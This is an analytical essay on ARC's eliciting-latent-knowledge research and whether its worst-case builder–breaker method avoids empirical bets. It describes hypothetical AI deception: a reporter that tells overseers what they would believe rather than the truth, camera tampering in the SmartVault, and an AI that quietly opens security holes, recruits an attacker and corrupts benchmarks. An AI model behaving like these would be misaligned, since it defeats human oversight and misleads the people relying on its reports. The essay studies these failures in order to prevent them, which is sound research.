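# Does the worst-case builder–breaker method for eliciting latent knowledge avoid empirical bets?

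## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the builder–breaker game

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report facts that it uses internally but that humans cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, posed it in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a document by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Closely related problems had been discussed for about ten years under names such as "ontology identification", and Christiano, Cotra and Xu write that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, were interested in the problem long before they were.

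ARC tied the problem to a research method that Christiano (2021) described in *My research methodology*. Most techniques for stopping an AI from deceiving people depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise to new situations, and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted techniques that work however those facts turn out, so ARC rejects a proposal as soon as someone can describe a plausible case in which it fails. If the method works as intended, a proposal that survives needs no bet on what future models will be like. Whether the method achieves this or only moves the bet into a less visible assumption depends on what ARC requires of a solution, what it counts as a failure, and which side has to prove what.

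### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues introduce the problem through an imaginary security system. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (motors, locks and other devices that act on the world). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them instead.

The core of this AI is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans watch predicted videos and judge how good they look. Another model learns to predict those judgments, and a search procedure then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted video looks good. The humans don't have to understand the actions, because they judge only the predicted videos.

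But they judge an action sequence by what the camera shows. Some sequence might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or leave the camera showing a picture of the diamond after it is gone. That sequence would look just as good as one that protects the diamond, and a powerful enough search may well find it.

Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras, which would help, but they decline to rely on them for two reasons. First, extra sensors may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and if they do work, that is at best "an empirical contingency". Second, the owner would have to keep installing equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending a person to look inside has the same problem, because a system that can corrupt a camera might also incapacitate the inspector and forge the report.

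ARC's alternative is to elicit what the predictor already "knows", in a loose sense of the word. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with it. Its computation must somehow have taken the tampering into account, so in that sense the predictor "knows" that the camera no longer shows the room. If an evaluator could ask it whether the diamond is still there and get a true answer, they could reject the bad plan without learning how the trick worked.

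### Two reporters with the same score

To get answers out of the predictor, developers can attach a second output, which ARC calls the reporter. It reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions asked in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on questions that humans can answer with confidence. For example, a weak AI could run the vault for a while and attempt only clumsy tampering that anyone can spot. Humans would label these episodes, and the reporter would learn to match the labels. The developers would hope that a reporter that answers easy questions honestly will also answer hard ones honestly.

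Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible on its face. To see how it could fail, they specify how the predictor reasons, which the story has so far left open. In their test case it uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine the probability of every complete state of affairs that the diagram can describe.

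The predictor's Bayes net has variables for the first part of the video (*v*₁), the action sequence (*a*), the second part of the video (*v*₂), and many others in between (*z*). Some of these others may be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room, and some as fine as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes *v*₁ and *a*, infers how probable the different values of *z* are, and predicts *v*₂. In this test case, the humans who label the data also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one, whose variables (*h*) stand for human concepts.

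A reporter could now produce its answers in two ways.

ARC wants the direct translator, which maps the predictor's picture of the world into human concepts, so that *h* = *f*(*z*) for some suitable function *f*. For example, the human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks which human description covers it.

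The human simulator ignores nearly everything in *z*. It uses only the video, the actions and the predicted continuation to compute *P*(*h* | *v*₁, *a*, *v*₂), with the human's net in place of the predictor's. It therefore fills in what the human *would* believe after seeing the same footage, whereas the direct translator fills in what the human *should* believe.

| What happens in the vault | Can humans label it reliably? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
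|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answer on every episode that humans can label reliably. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. They differ only in the last row, the case that eliciting latent knowledge is meant to address.

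Adding such hard episodes to the training set makes matters worse, because humans will mislabel undetectable tampering. The human simulator will reproduce their mistake, while the direct translator will be penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no errors. They think several methods could push the error rate low enough, and that a strategy robust enough to work on clean data would probably tolerate a few mistakes. This assumption helps whoever is proposing a solution, but the two reporters still score equally well in training.

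Christiano and colleagues use a Bayes net as a test case, but agree that any real predictor will reason in a messier way, with shortcuts, special cases and algorithms nobody has thought of. They defend the test case on three grounds. It is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. Realistic models will probably do something like Bayes net inference some of the time. And it would be odd for a training strategy to work on messy predictors but fail on a simple one, where we can at least say what an honest reporter would do. The third argument seems the strongest to me, though it is an intuition and they offer it as one.

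Christiano and colleagues make a judgment about research when they say that a method should handle the clean case before the messy one. They add that messiness might change when a failure appears without changing whether it appears. They also tried other simple pictures of a predictor, including one that makes logical deductions, and found that similar counterexamples defeated the same strategies.

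### The rules of the game

The exchange so far was one informal round of what ARC describes as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training on easy questions.
2. The breaker describes a test case, such as a predictor and a human who use different Bayes nets.
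3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, ask for more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all.

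If the builder wins the argument, the breaker must come up with another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy. ARC hopes to end with either a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for practical tests, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which would cast doubt on whether ELK is possible at all.

One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely that failure is. The breaker who described the human simulator never showed that training would find it. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss) would find. They consider that doubt enough to reject the strategy. A verdict against a strategy therefore means that nobody has ruled out its failure,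 not that it would fail on a real model.

This rule favors the breaker, who must in return produce an indisputable failure. The bad reporter must give a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, which amounts to three claims.

The model understands the question. It counts as understanding if, for instance, it can predict what humans would say about almost any hypothetical case that clarifies the words "diamond" and "room".

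The answer is unambiguously wrong if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original, but not if the thief replaces it atom by atom with new carbon over many years. Cotra explained to a reader in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center post that announced the work, that the means of the theft may lie far beyond human understanding so long as humans can understand the outcome.

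The model contains information showing that the answer is wrong. The best evidence for this is a case where the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event, but its reporter's answer is that the event did not take place.

Christiano and colleagues at ARC don't claim to have a definition of "know", but they list symptoms of knowing. The most informative is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and the model achieves a lower loss because that feature tracks it. They leave the final decision about whether a model knows something to human judgment, and they don't expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem. The lack of a definition does little harm for the strategies they discuss, because a human simulator that reports a stolen diamond as safe fails on any reasonable reading of "know". It would start to matter for a strategy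 whose failures were all debatable, and they would count reaching that stage as progress.

Readers of the announcement played their own rounds in the comments. One, as builder, proposed matching states in the AI's model with states in the human's model by comparing what each predicts will be observed under every possible action. Another, as breaker, imagined someone connecting the camera and the actuators to a box that runs the human's own model of an undisturbed vault. The tampered state would then lead to the same predicted observations as the safe one, so the proposed measure could not distinguish them. The builder replied that outside threats could still disrupt the box, so an accurate predictor would expect different observations in the two states. The breaker doubted that repairs of this general kind could work in the worst case but was "not at all confident", as often happens at step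 five of the game.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ELK strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A reader who reviewed the announcement after the contest still described ELK as an open problem. ARC's own work has since moved towards estimating a model's behaviour from its internal structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, describes this plan.

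### The price of honesty

A builder could easily win the game by proposing an AI so limited that it has no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC rules this out by requiring proposals to be competitive. A safe training method must roughly match the cost and performance of the unaligned benchmark, which is the ordinary method developers would otherwise use.

Christiano and colleagues state this semi-formally. The benchmark has an architecture *M* with adjustable parameters, a loss function *L*, and a procedure that picks the parameters to make *L* small. A solution supplies a modified architecture *M*⁺ that does the same job and can also answer questions. Training *M*⁺ must take similar computation to training *M*, and the trained model must run in similar time and achieve a similar loss when it isn't asked a question. When it is asked one, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to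 be worse than another.

The reason is economic. If searching for incomprehensible plans is an effective way to use AI, somebody will have a strong incentive to build systems that do it, and a safe method that costs far more won't remove that incentive. *My research methodology* therefore counts an uncompetitive algorithm as a failure. "Similar" is vague, however, and Christiano accepts that pen-and-paper reasoning cannot always make it precise. Even if an argument shows that the safe method costs more only by a bounded factor, it matters a great deal whether that factor is 1.01 or 101. He expects experiments to settle such questions.

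### Why ARC works on the worst case

Christiano and colleagues reject strategies that fail only in far-fetched circumstances, even though such strategies may work well in practice. They fear that a method that works on AI of about human ability may break down soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Any method that relies on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers has this weakness. The breakdown may also be hard to study in advance, since today's models may be too weak to exhibit it, and rapid progress in AI would shorten any warning. A strategy that works no matter how large the models become or what they learn would remove this worry.

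Their other reason is that working on the worst case makes research more convenient. A breaker can often describe one way for an algorithm to fail long before anyone could build and test it. Researchers can work with small, extreme examples that are easy to think about, since a worst-case strategy has to handle those too. If a solution exists, the demanding standard also narrows the search for it. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 percent.

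These reasons are independent. Someone could doubt that alignment methods will break suddenly and still find it useful to think about the worst case, or could share that fear and consider the builder–breaker game a poor response to it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a later discussion of the habit, warns that people often conflate the distinct reasons for assuming the worst, which leads to mistakes. ARC's fear is a claim about how AI development might go. It gives a reason to play the game, but a builder's proposal is no safer or more dangerous if the fear turns out to be exaggerated.

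### Better data, and how the breaker answers it

The human simulator scored the same as the direct translator because the training set contained only human judgments about footage. The natural remedy is a training set that includes cases where the human observer is wrong but the correct answer can be known. Christiano and colleagues try three ways to build such a set.

The first proposal is to have a trusted human operate the vault, try to fool other humans who watch, and then supply the labels. This helps because it is easier to carry out a trick than to spot one. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three others will check those, find nothing, and conclude that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized, while the direct translator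 answers correctly.

The breaker responds with a more diligent human simulator. A human could understand the operator's trick, and an observer who considered all hundred weaknesses would have caught it. The new reporter therefore does the best inference it can with the human's Bayes net, as if it were simulating an observer of unlimited patience. It goes wrong in training only when the predictor has missed the trick, and the direct translator goes wrong then too, so the two reporters again do equally well in training. Later the vault's AI finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that is missing from the human's net, and this reporter reports that the diamond is safe.

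The next strategy tries to extend the limits of human understanding. AI assistants help humans do science, in a broad sense that covers experiments, arguments and new concepts, until the humans understand whatever the vault's AI understands. The assistants could themselves be untrustworthy, so researchers have proposed several ways to keep them honest. These include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard questions into pieces small enough for a human to check. Christiano and colleagues grant the builder that all of this works, but argue that the strategy can still fail.

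Here the breaker objects that humans may need more compute than the predictor did to learn what it knows. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, while humans acquire theirs through changes that they understand, and nothing guarantees that both routes reach the same knowledge with the same compute. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might well take far more compute to train. If so, a developer limited to the benchmark's compute budget can learn only part of the science. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human this budget can produce will then pass every test in training but miss tampering that relies on the rest of the science.

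This counterexample depends heavily on the burden of proof, since nobody has shown that science is less efficient than gradient descent in the relevant cases. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that a builder could defeat the counterexample with a good argument that groups of humans can learn anything gradient descent can learn. They do not see how the builder would make that argument, or how anyone would catch out a breaker who answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether humans could have learnt some fact in a particular way. The breaker wins the round because the builder has no proof, which a critic may find unsatisfying but a worst-case standard requires.

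The last data-based strategy tries to close the gap in cost by giving gradient descent's advantages to the humans. Imitative generalization searches for the change to human beliefs that would make humans best at predicting the data. Let *z* now stand for a proposed change, and let the data consist of observations *x* with outcomes *y*. The procedure looks for the *z* that maximises

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

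where *P*(*z*) is how plausible humans find the change, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that humans who had adopted it would assign to each outcome. Models trained to imitate human judgments supply both quantities, since no human could assess every candidate. Christiano and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and again assume that the technical obstacles give way. Humans would then hold the best picture of the world that the benchmark's budget can buy, and could label cases that defeat the earlier simulators.

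### Ontology mismatch

The builder hopes that the search will add to human understanding while preserving familiar concepts, so that people learn about transistors and still think about diamonds. The procedure does not guarantee this. The best available Bayes net may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. It may also keep a variable's old label but change its meaning, which is worse if nobody notices. Humans who adopt such a net can predict the footage very well without knowing how to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

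*My research methodology* describes a case in which the formula itself can lead there. Suppose that the best model of the world works at the level of atoms, and that one can read the camera's data straight off the simulated atoms. Adding a claim about which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond does not improve any prediction, so the formula's second term stays the same. The first term can only fall, because adding a claim to a set never makes the set more probable. The search therefore favors leaving out the claim about diamonds, which is the one the vault's owner needs.

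ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the concepts the model uses to represent the world do not correspond to human ones. The simplest examples involve physics, such as a human who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms, but Christiano and colleagues consider such clean cases unlikely. An AI might instead predict social events from high-level regularities that never mention any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher or lower level, in which humans would not recognise the model's working parts as concepts. They point to language models, whose internal computations people could understand only in part, and think the rest could be either familiar material nobody has yet identified or something alien.

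The builder can reply that finding the right model of the world may be much harder than understanding it once found. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the program. Working out its rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code and the running simulation, people might discover in a few years how its parts correspond to everyday objects, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they saw it. Christiano and colleagues take this as a reason to think the problem soluble. But they want a procedure by which people could recognise the right correspondence for any Bayes net the breaker hands over, and this reply does not provide one.

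The builder then faces the original problem again. The model predicts very well, but at least two reporters fit the answers that humans trust equally well. Since more data had not separated the reporters, ARC next considered regularizers, which are training penalties that might favour the direct translator for being simpler or faster to compute than the human simulator.

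## What counts as an empirical bet

Any strategy that the breaker has defeated so far might still work in practice. Gradient descent may happen to produce the direct translator, or human science may happen to keep pace with the predictor. A developer who adopts such a strategy makes an empirical bet, because the strategy relies on an unverified assumption about the world and fails if that assumption is false.

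Under this definition, a claim is an empirical bet if it could have turned out otherwise, so that reasoning alone cannot settle it, if nobody has verified it by the time the developer relies on it, and if the method needs it to be true. An expectation that the method does not need is only an opinion. For example, Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to do something like Bayes net inference some of the time, but a strategy that worked on every kind of predictor would work whether or not they are right.

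Some bets are more dangerous than others. For each one, it helps to ask what would show the claim to be false and whether anyone would find out before the mistake did harm.

### Cameras and easy questions

Relying on extra cameras in the SmartVault, which ARC declined to do, is an empirical bet, because the cameras protect the diamond only if the AI never finds a plan that fools all of them at once. If it found one, the cameras would show the diamond in its place, just as they would if it were really there, so the owner could not use them to detect the failure. Years of good results would not help much either, since they would show only that the AIs used in those years had not fooled the cameras.

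A developer makes a similar bet by training a reporter on easy questions and hoping that it will answer hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this might work because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. This makes the bet more attractive, but it is still a bet. To show that it had failed, someone would have to find a wrong answer from the reporter to a question that humans cannot answer. Researchers can instead run experiments in which they know the answers and the people labelling the data do not, but they then have to assume that these experiments resemble the real case.

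In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau says that developers by default train models where they can check the answers, use them where they cannot, and "sort of hope that it works out". He proposes that they instead break the case for a system's safety into its assumptions, the experiments that would support them, and the methods that still need to be developed.

Christiano and colleagues think most people who are optimistic about alignment are implicitly making one of two bets. Some believe ELK will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AI. Others believe developers can get by with weaker AIs, trained on tasks humans can break into checkable pieces, and that these AIs will help find a lasting solution. A worst-case solution to ELK would make both bets unnecessary.

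### Four things that resemble empirical bets

Researchers also use the word "bet" for uncertainties of other kinds, which fail in different ways.

| What the developer relies on | What would show it false? | Would anyone find out before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| An empirical bet | A trained model unlike the one the developer assumed | Perhaps not, since failure can look like success |
| A mathematical conjecture | A disproof or a counterexample | Possibly, since the search needs no deployed model |
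| A quantity to measure before deployment | The measurement | Yes, if the measurement also holds for the deployed model |
| A limit of scope stated in advance | Nothing, since a limit is not a prediction | Users know about the limit from the start |
| The success of a research programme | Continued failure to produce a method | Yes, since there is no method to deploy |

ARC's researchers currently want to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, and to use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on his return as executive director, Christiano rests this plan on "two big bets", one of which is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. In the terms used here, that bet is a mathematical conjecture. It covers every computation, so its truth cannot depend on which networks developers train. Mathematicians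 can look for a counterexample today, although they first need a precise definition of a good explanation.

A method that relies on an unproved conjecture is still risky, because it can fail if the conjecture is false. This risk doesn't come from a guess about trained models, but it would if ARC weakened the conjecture to cover only the networks that developers actually produce. The conjecture's truth would then depend on what training on real data yields.

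In *My research methodology*, Christiano concedes that he expects most alignment schemes to depend on quantities that only experiments can measure, especially when someone has to argue that a scheme is competitive. One such quantity is the overhead, meaning how many times more resources a safe method needs than the benchmark. A scheme may also need models to perform some task "easily enough", such as modelling certain aspects of human preferences. Christiano thinks such abilities are unusually easy to check, since future models can probably do whatever the models of 2021 could do. He would be thrilled with a scheme that depended only on clearly defined quantities of this sort.

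An overhead is harder to extrapolate than an ability because it may grow with the model. If it were 1.01 for a small model but doubled with every tenfold increase in training compute, it would exceed 64 after six such increases. Developers who measured it only on small models would be making an empirical bet about the trend. But they would discover their mistake from the cost of the next training run, whereas the owner of the cameras might never discover theirs. The harm would come later, if the developers went back to the unaligned benchmark because of the expense.

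Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves in advance to what they call narrow elicitation, meaning straightforward questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood the situation. In their example, tiny machines in Bob's brain influence his neurons. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he replies "7". A reporter may attribute this to randomness, even though the machines caused it, because humans expect no further explanation of such a choice. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob replies "Paris". Humans would explain this by saying that he learnt the answer and is inclined to answer honestly. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and worked out the answer, a reporter that gives the usual explanation is unambiguously wrong.

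Restricting the questions in this way is not a bet, but the claim that narrow answers are enough for developers to deploy powerful AI safely goes further. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that they are enough, because if AI keeps people safe and gives them room to grow wiser, people can settle the harder questions later. One of several assumptions they list behind this argument is that an AI can keep humans safe and fairly happy without much difficulty while it pursues complex plans to gain influence. If this assumption about the world is false, people could come to harm even though every reporter is honest.

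The other bet in *Returning to ARC* is that finding good explanations for neural networks is tractable. Christiano hopes that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so that if gradient descent can produce the behaviour, it can also find the explanation. He considers this much riskier than the conjecture that explanations exist. Although the claim concerns trained networks, it is not an empirical bet for ARC, because if it is false, the search ends without an explanation and ARC has no method to offer. ARC will have lost time and money, but nobody will have trusted a dishonest reporter as a result. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will know within 6 to 12 months. The same claim would be an empirical bet for a developer who deployed a model relying on an unchecked explanation.

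### The target claim

Christiano and colleagues describe worst-case ELK as getting an AI to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally", where SGD is a common form of gradient descent. Let *P* be the set of models that ARC considers plausible, and let *H*(*S*, *M*) mean that strategy *S*, applied to model *M*, yields an honest reporter at a competitive cost. ARC is looking for a strategy *S* such that

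∀*M* ∈ *P*: *H*(*S*, *M*),

which means that for every model *M* in *P*, *S* yields an honest reporter. "Model" is shorthand here, because the breaker's test cases also specify how the humans reason and which reporter training finds.

ARC wants one strategy that works for every model in *P*. Finding a separate strategy for each model would be easier, but a developer would then have to know which model they had before choosing a strategy, and ARC wants to do without that kind of knowledge. In an early version of the goal, Christiano's *Scalable AI control* (2017) asked for an aligned counterpart to a given benchmark AI, nearly as efficient as the original, and noted that each possible AI poses a different problem. In the ELK version, the strategy may still depend on the benchmark's architecture, loss function and training procedure, which developers choose and therefore know, but not on what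 the trained model turns out to be like inside.

A single model in *P* on which *S* fails refutes the claim. A commenter on *My research methodology* compared ARC's procedure to counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique for generating computer programs automatically. Applied to ELK, it has four steps:

1. Choose a strategy *S* and start an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Look for a model in *P* on which *S* fails. If there is none, stop.
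3. Otherwise, add that model to the list and find a new *S* that works for every model on the list.
4. Return to step 2.

This makes the search manageable because step 3 deals with a short list rather than all of *P*. When the goal is a computer program, a solver can often establish at step 2 that no counterexample exists. ARC has only people trying to think of one, so if they fail, either *S* works on all of *P* or they have missed a counterexample.

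Another commenter pointed out this gap between knowing of no failure story and there being none. Christiano replied that the distinction would matter only once somebody had a strategy that nobody could break. Researchers would then look for a reason why no failure story is possible. He expects this to produce, at best, convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure, not "a proof-of-safety". Experiments could still reveal unanticipated failures, or places where reality does not quite match the theory.

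Even with a proof of the target claim, a developer can conclude that *S* makes their trained model, *M*\*, report honestly only if they also know that *M*\* belongs to *P*, which is a fact about the world. If *P* contained every logically possible model, *M*\* would belong to it automatically, but perhaps no strategy could handle them all. A smaller *P* makes a suitable strategy easier to find, but each exclusion adds a claim about *M*\*. Excluding a story because the world does not seem to work that way is an empirical bet if the strategy would fail in that story. A self-contradictory story can be excluded without risk, since no real model can match it.

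If every strategy looks hopeless, Christiano may add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible and discard the failure stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that humans with aligned AI can gain influence by whatever means an unaligned AI could use. He thinks it is valuable to discuss these assumptions concretely and explain precisely why they justify discarding a failure story.

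### Is pessimism also a bet?

Assuming the worst is less of a bet than assuming the best. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains this by comparison with cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption imagined an eavesdropper who reads every message. They did not need to believe that such eavesdroppers are common, because a method that keeps messages private from an eavesdropper also works when nobody is listening. A method that relies on nobody listening, however, can fail when someone is. Likewise, a strategy that works on all of *P* works on the mildest models in *P*, so ARC does not need the worst case to be real.

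But pessimism can make research harder. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. A commenter on Abram Demski's 2022 essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* objected that the game drives researchers into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter imagined a network that has learnt by prediction and imitation and now receives rewards for approaching a diamond. The network might associate the rewards with its concept of a diamond or with its concept of the training process. Experiments could already help show which is more likely, so the commenter saw no reason to assume the unfavourable outcome and abandon the approach.

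Demski replied that the builder can bring such arguments into the game. In his version, the builder may also argue that a plan will probably work, as long as they state the assumptions that make the breaker's scenario improbable. He wants few assumptions, each as plausible as possible, and preferably some redundancy among them. Suppose a plan has three assumptions, *A*, *B* and *C*, and three separate arguments for its safety, each using a different pair of assumptions. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds, so Demski gives the plan a safety margin of one. ARC's worst-case rule is stricter, since one plausible model that violates all three assumptions would defeat the plan.

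### The narrow claim and the broad claim

The claim that ARC avoids empirical bets can therefore mean two things. The narrow claim is that ARC's rule for rejecting proposals avoids them. If the breaker has missed nothing, a surviving proposal works on every model in *P*, so its success does not depend on which of them is the real one.

The broad claim is that the programme as a whole avoids empirical bets. This could be false even if the narrow claim is true, because it also requires that ARC can choose *P* without guessing what real models are like, that failed attempts to break a proposal are good evidence that it works, and that researchers make no empirical bet when they turn the proposal into a working system.

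## Which failure stories the method admits

A strategy that works on every model in *P* is reassuring only if *P* is broad enough, and ARC has no list of what *P* contains. It considers failure stories one at a time and asks whether each is plausible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls his definition of a plausible failure story "pretty vague", so the best guide to what he means by "plausible" is how he uses the word.

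### Plausible until shown otherwise

Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he calls "a pretty low bar". In one of his examples, an AI much like the one that runs the SmartVault gains influence in a way that no human would notice, and uses it to make the cameras show a convincing fiction. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but he accepts the story because he sees nothing in it that contradicts what he knows about the real world.

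He then tests the story by adding detail. The AI might alter some configuration files to open a security hole that nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. If the developers had asked it to design a computing cluster, the attacker might corrupt the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance. Each added detail could expose a hidden contradiction. In the comments he adds that a story is plausible exactly when there is some plausible way to fill in all its details. But he has to stop before he has filled them all in, since nobody can specify the billion parameters of an imaginary network one by one.

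A theoretical computer scientist who claims that an algorithm runs slowly on some graph can write down every point and line of that graph, but nobody can describe a whole world that completely. Christiano concedes that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He considers the difference one of degree, because theorists rarely write out the whole graph either. Modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually developed precise definitions.

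### The computer inside the simulation

Christiano uses "plausible" most loosely in his case against imitative generalization, in which an AI simulates the world atom by atom and the search leaves out the claim about diamonds. He calls the situation exotic and includes it partly to show how unusual a failure story he is willing to accept.

The story is inconsistent. The world that the AI has to predict includes the computer that runs the AI, so a complete simulation would have to model every atom of that computer while it runs the simulation. Christiano says this is impossible. One reason is that a computer uses many atoms to store a single bit, so it can't record the state of every atom inside it.

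This rescues imitative generalization only briefly. An AI that cannot simulate everything must reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than anything humans use. Christiano thinks an alien but simpler model is more realistic. Either way, a claim linking the model to diamonds adds nothing to its predictions, so the search still leaves that claim out. He grants that more detail might expose another contradiction, but concludes that this weaker version of the failure story could probably happen.

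Christiano accepts two objections to the original story, that no computer can simulate itself in full detail and that neural networks do not in practice learn to simulate physics at a low level. He used only the first, which holds whatever training produces. If he had discarded the story because of the second, he would have made the kind of empirical bet he wants to avoid.

Other stories meet other filters:

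| Failure story | Does it count? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI simulates every atom, including its own computer | No | No computer can do this |
| The AI's model is lower-level than human concepts, or alien | Yes | Nobody has found a contradiction |
| The AI is too weak to use natural language | No | Christiano wants to align capable models |
| The reporter answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana" | No | Christiano and colleagues expect realistic regularization to prevent it |
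| An unaligned AI gains influence by means that aligned AI cannot match | Not if Christiano assumes otherwise | He may need the assumption to make alignment possible |

Only the "banana" exclusion rests on what training tends to produce. Christiano and colleagues mention it in a footnote, to set absurd reporters aside while they discuss better data. If a final strategy needs the exclusion, it is an empirical bet, though one most people would accept. A developer could also turn the exclusion into a requirement by adding a regularizer that provably rules out such reporters.

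### Adding assumptions about the world

The last row of the table concerns the assumption discussed in Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if an unaligned AI could use a plan to shape the long-term future, humans with comparable aligned AI could adapt that plan to gain flexible influence, which they could later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from a game theory proof in which one player copies the other's supposed winning strategy.

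This could be false. For instance, it may be easier to build AI that pursues goals whose success is easy to check, which would favour whoever has such goals. If a method is safe only because Christiano discarded the stories in which this happens, the method relies on an empirical bet. That bet is about competition, and the reporter in the SmartVault could be honest whether or not the bet is correct. Christiano and colleagues need a similar assumption later, when they argue that honest answers would let humans direct a powerful AI safely.

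Christiano acknowledges that the search may end by identifying an empirical bet that any working approach must make. If every algorithm fails, he hopes to combine the failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, which he counts as a kind of success. He says this account could reveal, among other benefits, "additional empirical assumptions that would be necessary for any working approach to alignment".

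Christiano hopes it won't. In the comments he compares a deceptive AI to a program that unpacks a compressed file and lets the file record everything the user types. A careful programmer should be able to prevent this, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. A commenter objected that strong optimisation produces deception by default, and that nobody can yet sketch code to prevent it. Christiano agreed that deception is in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but said that it seems preventable, and that this intuition does not seem to depend on facts about what networks learn. The intuition explains why he looks for a worst-case method, but it is not evidence that a particular failure story is false.

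### How paranoid is the worst case?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, asked in the comments on *My research methodology* how the approach compares with others. He proposed five grades of caution, according to what people require before they are satisfied with an alignment scheme:

1. **Naive alignment:** they can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. **Typical-case alignment:** they have tried hard to imagine failures, and failure does not seem the most likely outcome.
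3. **Worst-case alignment:** they have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure.
4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** they also have an argument that the scheme won't fail, with concrete premises that each seem highly likely to be true.

Kokotajlo placed Christiano at grade three and asked what "plausible" meant. A loose standard of plausibility would turn worst-case alignment into ordinary paranoia, and a strict one into typical-case alignment.

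Christiano replied that he does not see grades three and four as very different, since plausibility is a spectrum and he sees no need to draw a firm line. He is content if the most plausible remaining failure story becomes less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously absurd. He regards grade five as a later stopping point in the same process, and the further researchers get, the more he expects experiments to replace this kind of theory.

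His treatment of the atoms story fits grade four, since he dropped it only because it was impossible. The grade affects whether the method needs empirical bets. Developers at grade two openly rely on what usually happens, whereas those at grade four exclude nothing possible and so need no bet about trained models, as long as they have thought of every failure. Grade five could reintroduce bets, because a highly likely premise can still be an unverified claim about the world, but everyone would at least see it written down.

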